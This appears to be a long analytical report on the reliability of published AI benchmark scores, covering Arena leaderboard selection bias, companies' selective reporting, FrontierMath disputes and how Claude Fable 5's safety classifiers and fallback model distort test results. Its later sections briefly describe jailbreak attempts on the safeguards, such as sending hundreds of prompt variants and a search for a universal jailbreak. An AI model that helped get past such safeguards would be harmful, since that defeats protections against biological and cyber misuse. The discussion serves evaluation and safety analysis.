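| Equal variants tested | Average excess of the best rating, in standard errors | In points, after about 5,000 votes each | In points, after about 1,000 votes each |
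|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6 | 14 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 8 | 18 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 9 | 20 |

These gains are useful when models have similar scores, but even 18 points would raise a win rate only from 50% to 52.6%. The Arena itself estimated an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the 12 points that the method above gives.

Singh and colleagues reported much larger effects from a simulation. In one place they gave a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and in another about 50 points from 20. The Arena objected that the simulated ratings came from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The Arena is right that the simulation doesn't measure anything about the Arena itself. For the best of 20 variants to score 50 points above the average, the variants' ratings need a standard deviation of about 27 points, several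 times the error after 3,000 votes. Luck in the voting can't produce that much variation, so the variants would have to differ in how much visitors like them.

The researchers entered the same small Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B, on the live site twice without telling the organisers that the copies were identical. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. The Arena pointed out that the margins of error overlap, and a gap of 17 points is ordinary for two ratings that each have a standard error of about 11. But that supports the researchers' argument, since a company that could choose between the two ratings would publish the higher one.

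They also entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B, both of which had been candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. Chance alone would produce a gap of 38 points or more only about 3% of the time, so visitors probably did prefer the higher-scoring one.

### What fresh votes can correct

The Arena's main defence was that it keeps collecting votes, so any bias from choosing the best variant "quickly goes to zero". This is right in the long run for the part of the bias that comes from luck. Suppose a company picks the best of 27 equal variants after 1,000 votes each, and the winner's rating is 18 points too high. If the winner gets 4,000 more votes and the Arena counts all 5,000, the average excess falls to about four points. If the Arena counts only the new votes, the excess disappears at once, although the rating is less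 precise until enough votes come in.

Companies advertise their ratings on launch day, before there are any fresh votes. Until the dispute, the Arena would announce a privately tested model's rating after 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. In May 2025 it decided that if a company had tested more than ten models at once, its model's rating would be labelled "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. Since September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it has marked any anonymously tested model "preliminary" at launch until the model has enough fresh votes. In July 2026 the Arena also recalculated the ratings of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards, using only votes from 1 July onwards.

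Real differences between variants remain however many votes are collected. If visitors prefer one version of a model and the company releases that version, its higher rating is correct. The Arena sees this as a benefit of private testing, because it helps companies find their best models. Singh and colleagues had already simulated a case in which a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one because its maker can pick the best of many variants while the other company submits only one. The winning variant is still better liked in that case, but its rating is misleading if readers treat it as a comparison of the two companies' general progress. A rating is also misleading when a variant has gained its votes through emoticons and formatting rather than better answers.

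Llama 4 Maverick had a different problem, which fresh votes could not have solved. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, a guide to the site's ranking software, includes a sample calculation on battles that the Arena released in July 2025. In that calculation, the experimental version is still in the top ten, just above Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its rating has a standard error of four points. So its second place in April was not mainly luck; voters liked it. More votes only gave a more precise rating of a model that nobody could download. To fix this, the Arena had to test the model that Meta had released.

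### The Arena's rules in 2026

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, allows a model on the leaderboard before its general release only if the provider confirms in writing that it is identical to the one the provider intends to release. The provider must also commit publicly to releasing the model within two weeks of the score and keep it available to the Arena for at least 30 days. If the released model differs, the Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can test the public version. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the version of 30 April, requires the same written confirmation.

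Under these rules, Meta could not have listed its experimental version without either releasing it or making a false statement. The policy does not specify how the Arena would detect a difference between the tested and released models, and detection may depend on users like those who noticed in 2025. The same model can also behave differently in a company's product if the system prompt is different. The April version of the policy let providers choose a system prompt for tests of public models, but this option no longer appears in the current version.

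*The Leaderboard Illusion* made five recommendations, and the current policy clearly meets only one of them.

| Recommendation | Current policy | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | The Arena shares private results only with the provider, who can withdraw a variant during testing | No |
| Set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time | Providers may test several, "subject to our system's constraints" | No |
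| Retire proprietary, open-weight and open-source models at equal rates | The policy gives reasons for retiring a model but sets no equal rates | No |
| Choose battles so as to reduce uncertainty in the ratings | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments for "leaderboard integrity" and user experience | Partly |
| List all the models that have left the site | A public list records every model retired from battles | Yes |

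The Arena now weights votes so that a model's rating doesn't depend on how often it appears in battles. This addresses bias in the ratings, but companies whose models appear more often still have a data advantage because they receive more requests. The Arena also continues to share conversations from private tests with the companies to help them improve their models.

Publishing every private score would do the most to expose selection. A reader who saw that a rating was the best of 27 could make the correction in the table above. One reasonable objection is that companies would stop bringing unfinished models to a site that published every failure, and visitors enjoy trying those models early. The Arena could address much of this objection by publishing only the number of variants a company had tested, which would reveal little about any of them. Singh and colleagues asked for this number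 as well.

The Arena is now a company with commercial ties to the developers it ranks. It announced $150 million of funding in January 2026, and it sells evaluations to businesses and model developers. The developers still don't control the people who vote, but outsiders have more reason to check the Arena's work. They can use its open-source ranking software and a public history of its leaderboards. In May 2025 the Arena promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard so that anyone could reproduce the ratings, but under its current policy it commits to releasing only "a fraction of the data".

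## The scores companies announced in 2025 and what outside reruns found

Meta's second place on the Arena was a genuine score for a model that nobody could download. Most of the scores in 2025 launch announcements came from the developers, and readers had reason to worry that a company might have published only some of its results or that the published ones might be wrong. Inaccurate scores turned out to be the smaller problem. Outsiders who repeated the tests usually got similar numbers, but companies reported such different sets of benchmarks that their models were often hard to compare.

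### Which benchmarks companies reported

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Seven of the developers were American or European, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and four were Chinese. The announcements of 27 models mentioned no benchmarks, and those of the other 112 mentioned 231 different benchmarks in total. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release.

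These percentages count every benchmark once, including popular ones mentioned in dozens of releases, so the fragmentation looks worse than it would to someone reading the announcements. The study's counts imply that 49 benchmarks appeared in six or more releases, and that all 231 together had at least 680 mentions. The 89 that appeared only once therefore made up at most 13% of mentions.

Still, even the most common benchmark, AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, appeared in only 46.8% of the releases. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the 15th in 16.0%. If developers had chosen benchmarks independently for each release, two releases picked at random would both have reported AIME 2025 about 22% of the time and the tenth benchmark about 6% of the time. Developers probably repeat some of their own choices, which would make a match more likely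 between two models from one company and less likely between two from rivals.

Different groups of developers also favored different benchmarks. GPQA Diamond, a science test with 198 questions, was the most popular among western developers and eighth among Chinese ones. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, ranked first for open-weight models and 14th for closed ones. Anyone comparing a closed American model with an open Chinese one would have found fewer scores in common than the averages suggest.

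Companies that reported the same benchmark sometimes disagreed about what it measured. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a test of programming, but only 53.7% of the releases that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A reader who compares two models' "reasoning" sections may therefore be comparing programming scores with chemistry scores.

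Criticism of a benchmark did little to discourage companies from using it. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. More than 60% of the year's mentions of that test came after the report. Companies also advertised results on their own tests, and Baack and colleagues counted ten created by OpenAI.

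The study covers announcements but not system cards or technical papers, so its figures reflect only part of what companies disclosed. A company could omit a benchmark from its launch post and report it in a system card the same day. The figures also can't show which tests companies ran but never published. The data cover only one year, so they don't show whether the fragmentation is getting worse.

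Some of the variety in which benchmarks developers report is also harmless. The 139 releases include models that produce images, audio or video, and a mathematics score isn't relevant to an image generator. A developer may also drop a benchmark because every leading model now scores near the maximum, or because the questions have leaked into training data. A missing score is therefore at most weak evidence of a bad result.

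### Gaps in more specialised reporting

For testing in languages other than English, the gaps go beyond the choice of benchmarks. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, checked 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and gave each one point for each of five disclosures:

- the mix of languages in the training data
- a result on any multilingual test
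- the languages tested
- a method for detecting contamination
- the findings of a contamination check

The 15 open-weight models averaged 2.47 points out of five, compared with 0.75 for the eight closed models. About a third of the releases reported no multilingual test. Only three, all open-weight models, reported any check for contamination.

Closed models scored lower than open ones partly because their developers keep training details secret. No developer of a closed model disclosed the model's mix of training languages or reported a contamination check, so closed models earned points only on the two items about tests, where they got six of the 16 available. Commercial secrecy hardly explains that poor result, since a list of tested languages reveals very little. Reports of safety testing in several languages were even rarer, covering only four of the 23 releases, including Anthropic's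 Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Outside tests are also uncommon in the technical reports that accompany open-weight models. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined a random sample of 40 such reports from 2020 to 2026 and found that eight included a third-party evaluation. Developers had rerun the comparison models under a single setup in eight reports, and had copied at least some of the comparison scores from other reports in 22. If a new model beats a copied score by three points, the reader can't tell whether the difference comes from the model or the test harness.

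Two language models did the coding for this study, and a third settled their disagreements. A script confirmed that each passage they quoted was in the report, but no person had checked their interpretations. The coders agreed fairly well on the items about outside evaluation and copied scores, so those counts are probably close. The sample leaves out models without a linked paper, which are the least documented. But anyone can download and test these models after release, so many of the other 32 may have had independent results later, though not in time for readers on launch day.

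### Epoch AI's reruns on GPQA Diamond

To check published scores, Epoch AI compared the announced GPQA Diamond score with its own for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. All scores are in percent.

| Model | Announced score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
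| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −1.00 |

The last column is the result of a z-test, which divides the gap between two scores by the standard error. For GPT-5 it is

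z = (85.7 − 84.5) / 2.2 = 0.55.

If OpenAI's score and Epoch AI's differed only by chance, a gap at least this large would appear about 59% of the time. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if chance would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time, which requires a z above 1.96 or below -1.96. None of the eight gaps is close to that threshold. The released version of Maverick roughly matched the announced GPQA Diamond score, even though Maverick's Arena rating came from a different version.

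However, the test can reliably detect only large errors. With a standard error of 2.2, the gap must exceed 1.96 × 2.2, or 4.3 points, to be significant. If OpenAI had announced 87.5%, three points above Epoch AI's figure, z would have been 1.36 and the difference would not have been significant. Under the test's assumptions, Epoch AI would detect a three-point inflation only about 27% of the time, and the inflation would have to be about six points to be detected 80% of the time.

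A three-point difference can matter because the announced scores of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 were within 1.8 points of each other, so inflation too small for the test to detect could have changed their order. Comparing the developer's and Epoch AI's results question by question would, in principle, be a more sensitive test. Much of the standard error comes from the small number of questions, and this comparison would remove that part because both used the same 198. It would require the individual answers from the developers' runs, but announcements usually give only a percentage.

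The developers' scores in the table may have a small upward bias. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside tester that Mistral had endorsed. Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference was 1.1 points. If each score were equally likely to be above or below Epoch AI's, at least six of the seven would be above it about 6% of the time. This is weak evidence, and there could be an innocent explanation, such as developers knowing which settings suit their own models.

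The comparison also leaves out the clearest known disagreement, a ten-point gap (z > 3) for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because it uses one model per developer and Anthropic's is the later Opus 4.1. GPQA Diamond is also one of the easiest benchmarks to repeat, so agreement on its multiple-choice questions doesn't ensure that scores for agents would hold up as well. On tau-bench, where a model deals with a simulated customer, the Chinese developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and a standard one, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*.

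### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

The largest dispute over an announced score in this period was about mathematics. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a benchmark of hundreds of unpublished problems that Epoch AI developed with more than 60 mathematicians. A typical problem would take a specialist hours or days. The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so a program can check them and a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. None of the six leading models that Epoch AI tested in November 2024 solved more than 2% of the problems.

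On 20 December, OpenAI announced a new model called o3. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's chart gave o3 a score of 25.2% on FrontierMath, against a previous best of 2.0%. Willison (2024), in *Live blog*, noted with some disappointment that OpenAI's title for the event, "Early evals for OpenAI o3", seemed to mean there would be no model to try. Early access was limited to researchers, who had to apply to do safety testing.

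OpenAI released o3 to customers on 16 April 2025, and two days later Epoch AI published its own result of about 10%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes three possible reasons Epoch AI gave for the gap. OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, let the model compute for longer on each problem, or used a different set of problems. The third was possible since an edition from November 2024 had 180 problems and the edition Epoch AI ran had 290.

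If the larger set contained the smaller one, the change of problems cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. A model that solved those 45 and none of the 110 additional problems would score 15.5% on the full 290, but the released model solved only about 29 problems. It must therefore have missed at least a third of the original 45 for some other reason, such as a difference in the model version, the amount of computation or the harness.

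According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the one ARC Prize had tested in December, that it was tuned for chat and other products, and that customers could not buy as much computing effort as the December version had used. On ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize's first series of puzzles, the December model scored 76% with limited computation and 88% with much more. The released model, tested in April, scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort.

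At high effort, the released model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because the model had answered too few. The puzzles it answered also tended to be the easier ones. OpenAI said that it had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in the December model's training and had not trained the released model directly on it, so some of the fall in score may reflect less practice with the puzzles. ARC Prize's results show that customers got a different model, but not how much the difference affected performance on FrontierMath.

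OpenAI had given some warning of the difference. Mark Chen, its head of research, said at the December event that the score of over 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used a lot of computation for each answer. The December chart also included a lower score, close to the one Epoch AI later found. When the model came out, OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the company had optimised it for speed and ordinary use, and that benchmark results might differ.

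So the 25.2% may well have been accurate for the model and settings that produced it. But outsiders had no independent result for the deployed model, and could not get one for nearly four months because OpenAI had not deployed it, so they had no good way to judge how much of the advance would reach customers. A similar gap appeared with o3-mini, a smaller model. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts that OpenAI reported o3-mini solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt when it used a programming tool, while Epoch AI got 11% with its own harness.

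### OpenAI's funding of the benchmark

When OpenAI announced its FrontierMath score, few people knew that the company had also paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was still preparing as a holdout set. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

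The contract also barred Epoch AI from disclosing the funding without OpenAI's permission. Epoch AI asked for permission before introducing the benchmark in November 2024 and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper did not mention OpenAI's support, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the forum post that drew attention to the matter. The fifth version, released around the time of the announcement, thanked the company in a footnote. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's funding. Epoch AI accepted that it should have told them, since the contract did not prevent it from saying that an AI company was paying.

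A company that holds the questions and answers can benefit without training a model on them. It can try several harnesses and keep the one that scores best, or choose between versions of a model by their results. Rival companies could do neither with FrontierMath. An OpenAI researcher publicly denied that the company had trained o3 on the problems or used them to guide its development. The released model's score of 10% offers some support for the denial, because a model that had been taught the answers would probably have scored higher in April. But the released model was a different one, so this is not strong evidence.

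The holdout set was a sensible remedy, but it had too few problems to detect a small advantage reliably. OpenAI would see the 50 problems but not their solutions, so it could not check its answers. A score of 25% on 50 problems has a standard error of about six points. If access to the solutions had raised OpenAI's score from 10% to 25%, the holdout would probably have revealed it, but an advantage of five points could easily have gone unnoticed.

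FrontierMath was therefore less independent than it looked in December 2024, because OpenAI had run the test itself on questions it owned. Epoch AI's run in April was independent in that OpenAI did not control the run or its publication, though OpenAI still owned most of the problems.

### Errors in the problems

Both o3 results also came from a version of the benchmark with many faulty problems. Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated from a second review of a sample that about one problem in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, a new AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version followed on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, or 42% of the original 350.

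Outsiders had little chance of finding these faults because Epoch AI had published only 12 of the problems. Keeping the rest private protected the benchmark from contamination but also hid an error rate much higher than first estimated. The mathematicians who checked the problems before publication had also missed most of the errors.

A wrong official answer usually makes a correct solution count as a failure, so the errors in FrontierMath lowered the highest score a model could fairly reach. In October 2025, the best single-run score was 29%, and models had solved 57% of the problems at least once across all their attempts. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) took these figures as a sign of what the models could do, but the errors probably accounted for part of the limit.

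Epoch AI now estimates that 43% of the problems in the first version's main set and 40% of its hardest problems had errors, and it adjusts old scores when combining them with other benchmarks. If only 57% of the problems were sound, a score of 25.2% becomes about 44% and a score of 10% becomes about 18%. This correction is rough, because the 180 problems in the November edition may have had a different error rate. It barely changes the dispute over o3, because the announced score is still about two and a half times the measured one. Faulty problems affect every model, so they distort the models' scores more than their ranking.

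### Scores that changed within a day

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 included FrontierMath scores, some of which changed after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement. Astra's score on the hardest problems stayed at 97.6%. The score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 began at 87.8%, dropped to 78% within three hours and was at 83% the next day. The score for OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 83% to 80.5% and then returned to 83%.

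These swings look large because the test is small. The corrected set of hardest problems has 43 problems, two of them public, and the announced percentages all fit a test of the other 41. Astra had solved 40. Fable 5.1's score fell from 36 problems to 32 and then rose to 34. Each problem is worth 2.4 percentage points, and a score of 83% has a standard error of about six points.

OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points and that it had made the changes to give its best estimate of the models customers could use. But it raised Sol's score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, from 5.5% to 11.5%, and later said that the higher figure came from a reasoning level that was not for sale. It was considering going back to 5.5%. OpenAI's o3 score had the same problem, but this mistake inflated the score of OpenAI's older model, which made the new one look like less of an advance. Other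 revisions raised Anthropic's scores on a health benchmark, so the changes did not all favour OpenAI.

Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Forlini that late changes are normal because the model and its settings often still change in the last days before a launch. He wanted companies to say what changed in a test whenever they revise a score. That would take very little effort, and readers wouldn't need an internet archive to find out.

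### When accurate scores still mislead

The evidence that published scores are accurate is reasonably good for simple tests and poor for others. Epoch AI's comparison makes large errors unlikely on GPQA Diamond, and the o3 score looks more like one for a different product than a false one. Even if every published score were exactly right, selective reporting alone could still make one model look better than another.

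If two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks, each will score higher on some of them. Suppose the differences follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of three points, and one model's developer announces only the five benchmarks on which its lead is largest. The announced lead will be 3.6 points on average, and an auditor who reran those five tests would confirm every score, although neither model is better overall.

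Checking individual scores therefore does little to detect selective reporting. The auditor would need to know about the other 15 tests, which a company could disclose by listing every benchmark it ran on the final model, including those whose results it does not publish. Baack and colleagues' figures show that readers could seldom tell whether companies chose their benchmarks selectively, not that companies did so. Missing results matter more when they concern danger, as with the omissions in some companies' reports on biological and chemical risks.

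A common list of benchmarks for every launch would make comparison easier, but developers would train for the listed tests. The tests would soon become too easy or leak into training data, as happened to SWE-bench Verified. A fixed list would also have suited the image and audio models among the 139 releases poorly. Rerunning rivals' models under one setup, which Türkoğlu recommends, reduces differences in harness but still lets the developer choose the tests.

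Benchmarking works better when an outside group chooses the tests before it knows the results and runs every model the same way. Epoch AI does this for the benchmarks it runs itself, and a few such scores are more useful to a buyer or forecaster than a long table from each company. But the group can't start until it has access to the model, and it may not have long before the company withdraws it. OpenAI (2025) has since added a note to its o3 launch post saying that the model is no longer in ChatGPT and that its API version is due for withdrawal.

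## Independent tests of Claude Fable 5, 2026

Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on sale on 9 June 2026, and outside testers could use it that day or earlier, whereas testers had waited nearly four months for o3. But filters blocked some of their questions, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, often answered instead. Although the tests were independent and covered the model on sale, the results were hard to compare because the testers handled blocked questions differently. One tester would not send its private questions at all.

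### One model in two versions

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to everyone and limited Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies.

Fable 5's safeguard classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. Flagged requests went to Opus 4.8 instead, an arrangement called fallback. Anthropic reported that fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that in the rest Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

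The effect of a flag depended on how a tester accessed the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, explains that Anthropic's own apps switched to Opus 4.8 automatically. The API, which most testers used, returned a refusal unless they had turned fallback on. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had done the work. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Three Stakeholders, One Safeguard Update* reports that an update on 11 June made fallbacks visible and added machine-readable refusal codes.

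Anthropic used the classifiers mainly because the model might give attackers help they could not get from a search engine. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and was no longer certain that this was enough. In one test, Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, without any specific training for the task. The skill is useful in gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore diverted most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, and accepted overly broad filters so that it could release the model sooner.

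Those are good reasons to restrict a product, but they don't require a developer to hide how often its filters affect a particular test. Anthropic did publish some of these rates. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's system card reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through.

### Three ways to score a refusal

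Suppose Fable 5 refuses a share *r* of the questions in a test. It answers the rest with accuracy *a*, and Opus 4.8 answers the refused ones with accuracy *b*. A tester who accepts the fallback answers gets a blended score:

blended score = (1 − *r*)*a* + *rb*.

A tester who counts each refusal as a failure gets

strict score = (1 − *r*)*a*.

A third option is to leave out the refused questions and report *a* alone.

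Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its launch, with Anthropic's cooperation, and used the blended score. Fable 5 came first on Artificial Analysis's main index with 64.9, about five points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fallback occurred on about 8% of tasks across the index, mostly science questions, and on 9% of Humanity's Last Exam, where Fable 5 scored 53%. On GDPval-AA, a test of office and professional work, it occurred on only 2% of tasks.

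Blending narrows the gap between the new model and the old one. If Opus 4.8 does as well in its fallback role as when tested alone, the two models score the same on the refused questions, and Fable 5's lead comes entirely from the questions it answered. The blended lead is then (1 − *r*) times the lead on those questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5's blended lead over Opus 4.8 was a little over seven points, which implies a lead of nearly eight on the questions it answered. A strict score would probably also have put Fable 5 ahead, since Opus 4.8 would have had to answer more than about 78% of the refused questions correctly to reverse the order.

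On the science test GPQA Diamond, the scoring rule made a much larger difference. In *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the independent testing company Vals AI explains that it turned on fallback because the API refused so many questions, especially in biology and cybersecurity. Fable 5's blended score was 93.18%. Vals AI also published strict scores, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a strict score of 55.56% on GPQA Diamond, which moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

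The two scores narrow down the share of refusals, assuming they come from the same runs. The difference between them is 37.62 points, which equals *rb*, the share of all questions that Opus 4.8 got right after a refusal. Opus 4.8 can't have answered more questions correctly than it received, so *r* must be at least 37.6%. Fable 5 can't have got more than 100% of its own questions right, so *r* is at most 1 − 0.5556, or 44.4%. If *a* was close to 93%, then

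*r* = 1 − 55.56/93 = 0.40,

or about 80 of the 198 questions. Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered must have been at least 89%, so the drop to 94th place came from refusals rather than wrong answers.

On the Vals Index, which combines several Vals tests, strict scoring lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. A reader who saw only the index would not have known that Fable 5 refused about two in five questions on a standard science test.

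Tessl, which sells tools for AI agents, compared Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on the 917 tasks that both models completed. Fable 5 averaged 92.9 points and Opus 4.8 averaged 92.0. Tessl left out 26 tasks that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 finished. If those tasks count as zeros for Fable 5, its average falls to 90.3, and Opus 4.8 has the higher average unless it scored below 32 on average on those 26 tasks. Fable 5 refused less than 3% of the tasks, but that was probably enough to reverse the close result.

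Refusal rates can also reach either extreme. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, a programming test. With *r* = 1, the blended score is Opus 4.8's score and the strict score is zero, so neither measures Fable 5's ability. Yet Endor Labs, a software security company, ran Fable 5 on 200 security-related coding tasks and saw no refusals. A test's subject therefore doesn't reliably predict its refusal rate, so testers have to measure the rate each time.

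### The unresolved split in Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested models on long professional tasks, such as building a 3D model or auditing legal documents. Experts in 55 fields supplied the tasks from projects they had already completed. A program usually marks the finished files, and a model passes a task only if it gets full credit. In Claude Code, Fable 5 passed 22.0% of the public tasks and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% in OpenAI's Codex. Fable 5's run cost $2,402, and GPT-5.5's cost $570.

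According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testers also separated the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone from those in which the safeguards had brought in Opus 4.8. The pass rates were 22.8% and 17.6%. If *d* is the share of diverted tasks, the overall rate should be

22.0 = (1 − *d*) × 22.8 + *d* × 17.6,

so *d* = 0.8/5.2, or about 15%. Rounding could move this to anywhere between 13% and 17%. But the same article reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, which would give an overall rate of 21.0%.

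The discrepancy affects the comparison with GPT-5.5. If 35% of tasks were diverted and the rates of 17.6% and 22.0% are right, Fable 5 must have passed about 24.4% of the tasks it completed alone. That would put it slightly ahead of GPT-5.5, which the article lists at 23.8% in this comparison, instead of slightly behind. The two shares may count different things. For example, the larger one might include every task on which a classifier acted in any of several runs. It is therefore unclear from the published figures which model did better on the undiverted tasks.

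Opus 4.8 could also take over in the middle of a task, with the project nearly finished or a bad plan already in place. The 17.6% pass rate is therefore for two models working in turn, and is weak evidence of how either would have done alone.

### Which score to use

Testers had reason to measure both what the underlying model could do and what a customer would receive. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* objects that a score taken without the classifiers describes a version the public can't use. That is a good objection for a reader choosing a product, but a forecaster of AI progress wants to know what developers can build, whether or not they sell it without classifiers.

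The best available figure for forecasting is Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered, compared with other models' accuracy on the same questions. Blended scores understate the advance when the fallback model is weaker, and strict scores can make AI appear to have become worse at science. Even the best figure leaves out the subjects that the filters cover most heavily, so a forecast of progress in biology would need tests of Mythos 5 or another version with those safeguards removed.

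Buyers should use the blended score if their product will have fallback turned on, and the strict score if it won't. They also need the refusal rate for their own kind of work. A web developer could probably ignore the classifiers, but a biology laboratory might pay for Fable 5 and get most of its answers from Opus 4.8. Price also matters, since Fable 5 cost $1.25 per task in Tessl's tests, compared with $0.74 for Opus 4.8.

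Safety assessments need separate tests with and without the safeguards. Tests without them measure how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed. Anthropic's outside testers had found no universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the filters on any request, but the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Tests with the safeguards on measure how much help an attacker would get, including from Opus 4.8's fallback answers. In those tests, refusing a dangerous request counts as a success, but refusing an ordinary exam question doesn't make anyone safer, so the 55.56% on GPQA Diamond doesn't measure safety either.

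A tester who publishes *r*, *a* and *b* for each benchmark gives all three groups most of what they need. To do this, the tester must record which model answered each question but doesn't need any extra runs.

### Data retention and private test sets

Anthropic also began keeping all prompts and answers from Fable 5, Mythos 5 and any later models of similar ability for 30 days, saying that some attacks show up only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. Anthropic promised to log every instance of human access to the stored data, to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train models on it.

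The change applied to organisations whose contracts had let them use Claude without Anthropic storing their data. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already kept their data. The testers affected were those most careful with their questions. ARC Prize requires zero-retention agreements with every company whose models it tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 and said it would publish results if it could test without handing over the questions.

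The direct risk of contamination was small if Anthropic kept its promise not to train on the data. But ARC Prize couldn't check whether it did, and a leaked test set is expensive to replace. An exception for one company would also have made it harder to refuse other companies. The risk is greater for testers who ask about biology or hacking, because flagged conversations can go to human reviewers and stay stored for more than 30 days.

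Retention did not stop every test with private questions. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Epoch AI measured Fable 5 at 87% on the benchmark's first three tiers and 88% on the hardest. Epoch AI may have had different terms than ARC Prize did, or been more willing to accept the risk. When Anthropic later released Claude Opus 5, a headline in The Decoder put it well ahead of Fable 5 on the ARC benchmark. A Fable 5 result therefore seems to have existed by then, but it's unclear whether it came from ARC Prize's private games.

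Anthropic has since told some organisations that they can use Fable without retention. Giving established testers the same permission would solve most of the problem with little loss of security, since Anthropic knows who they are and could agree with them in advance on the kinds of questions.

### The withdrawal and return

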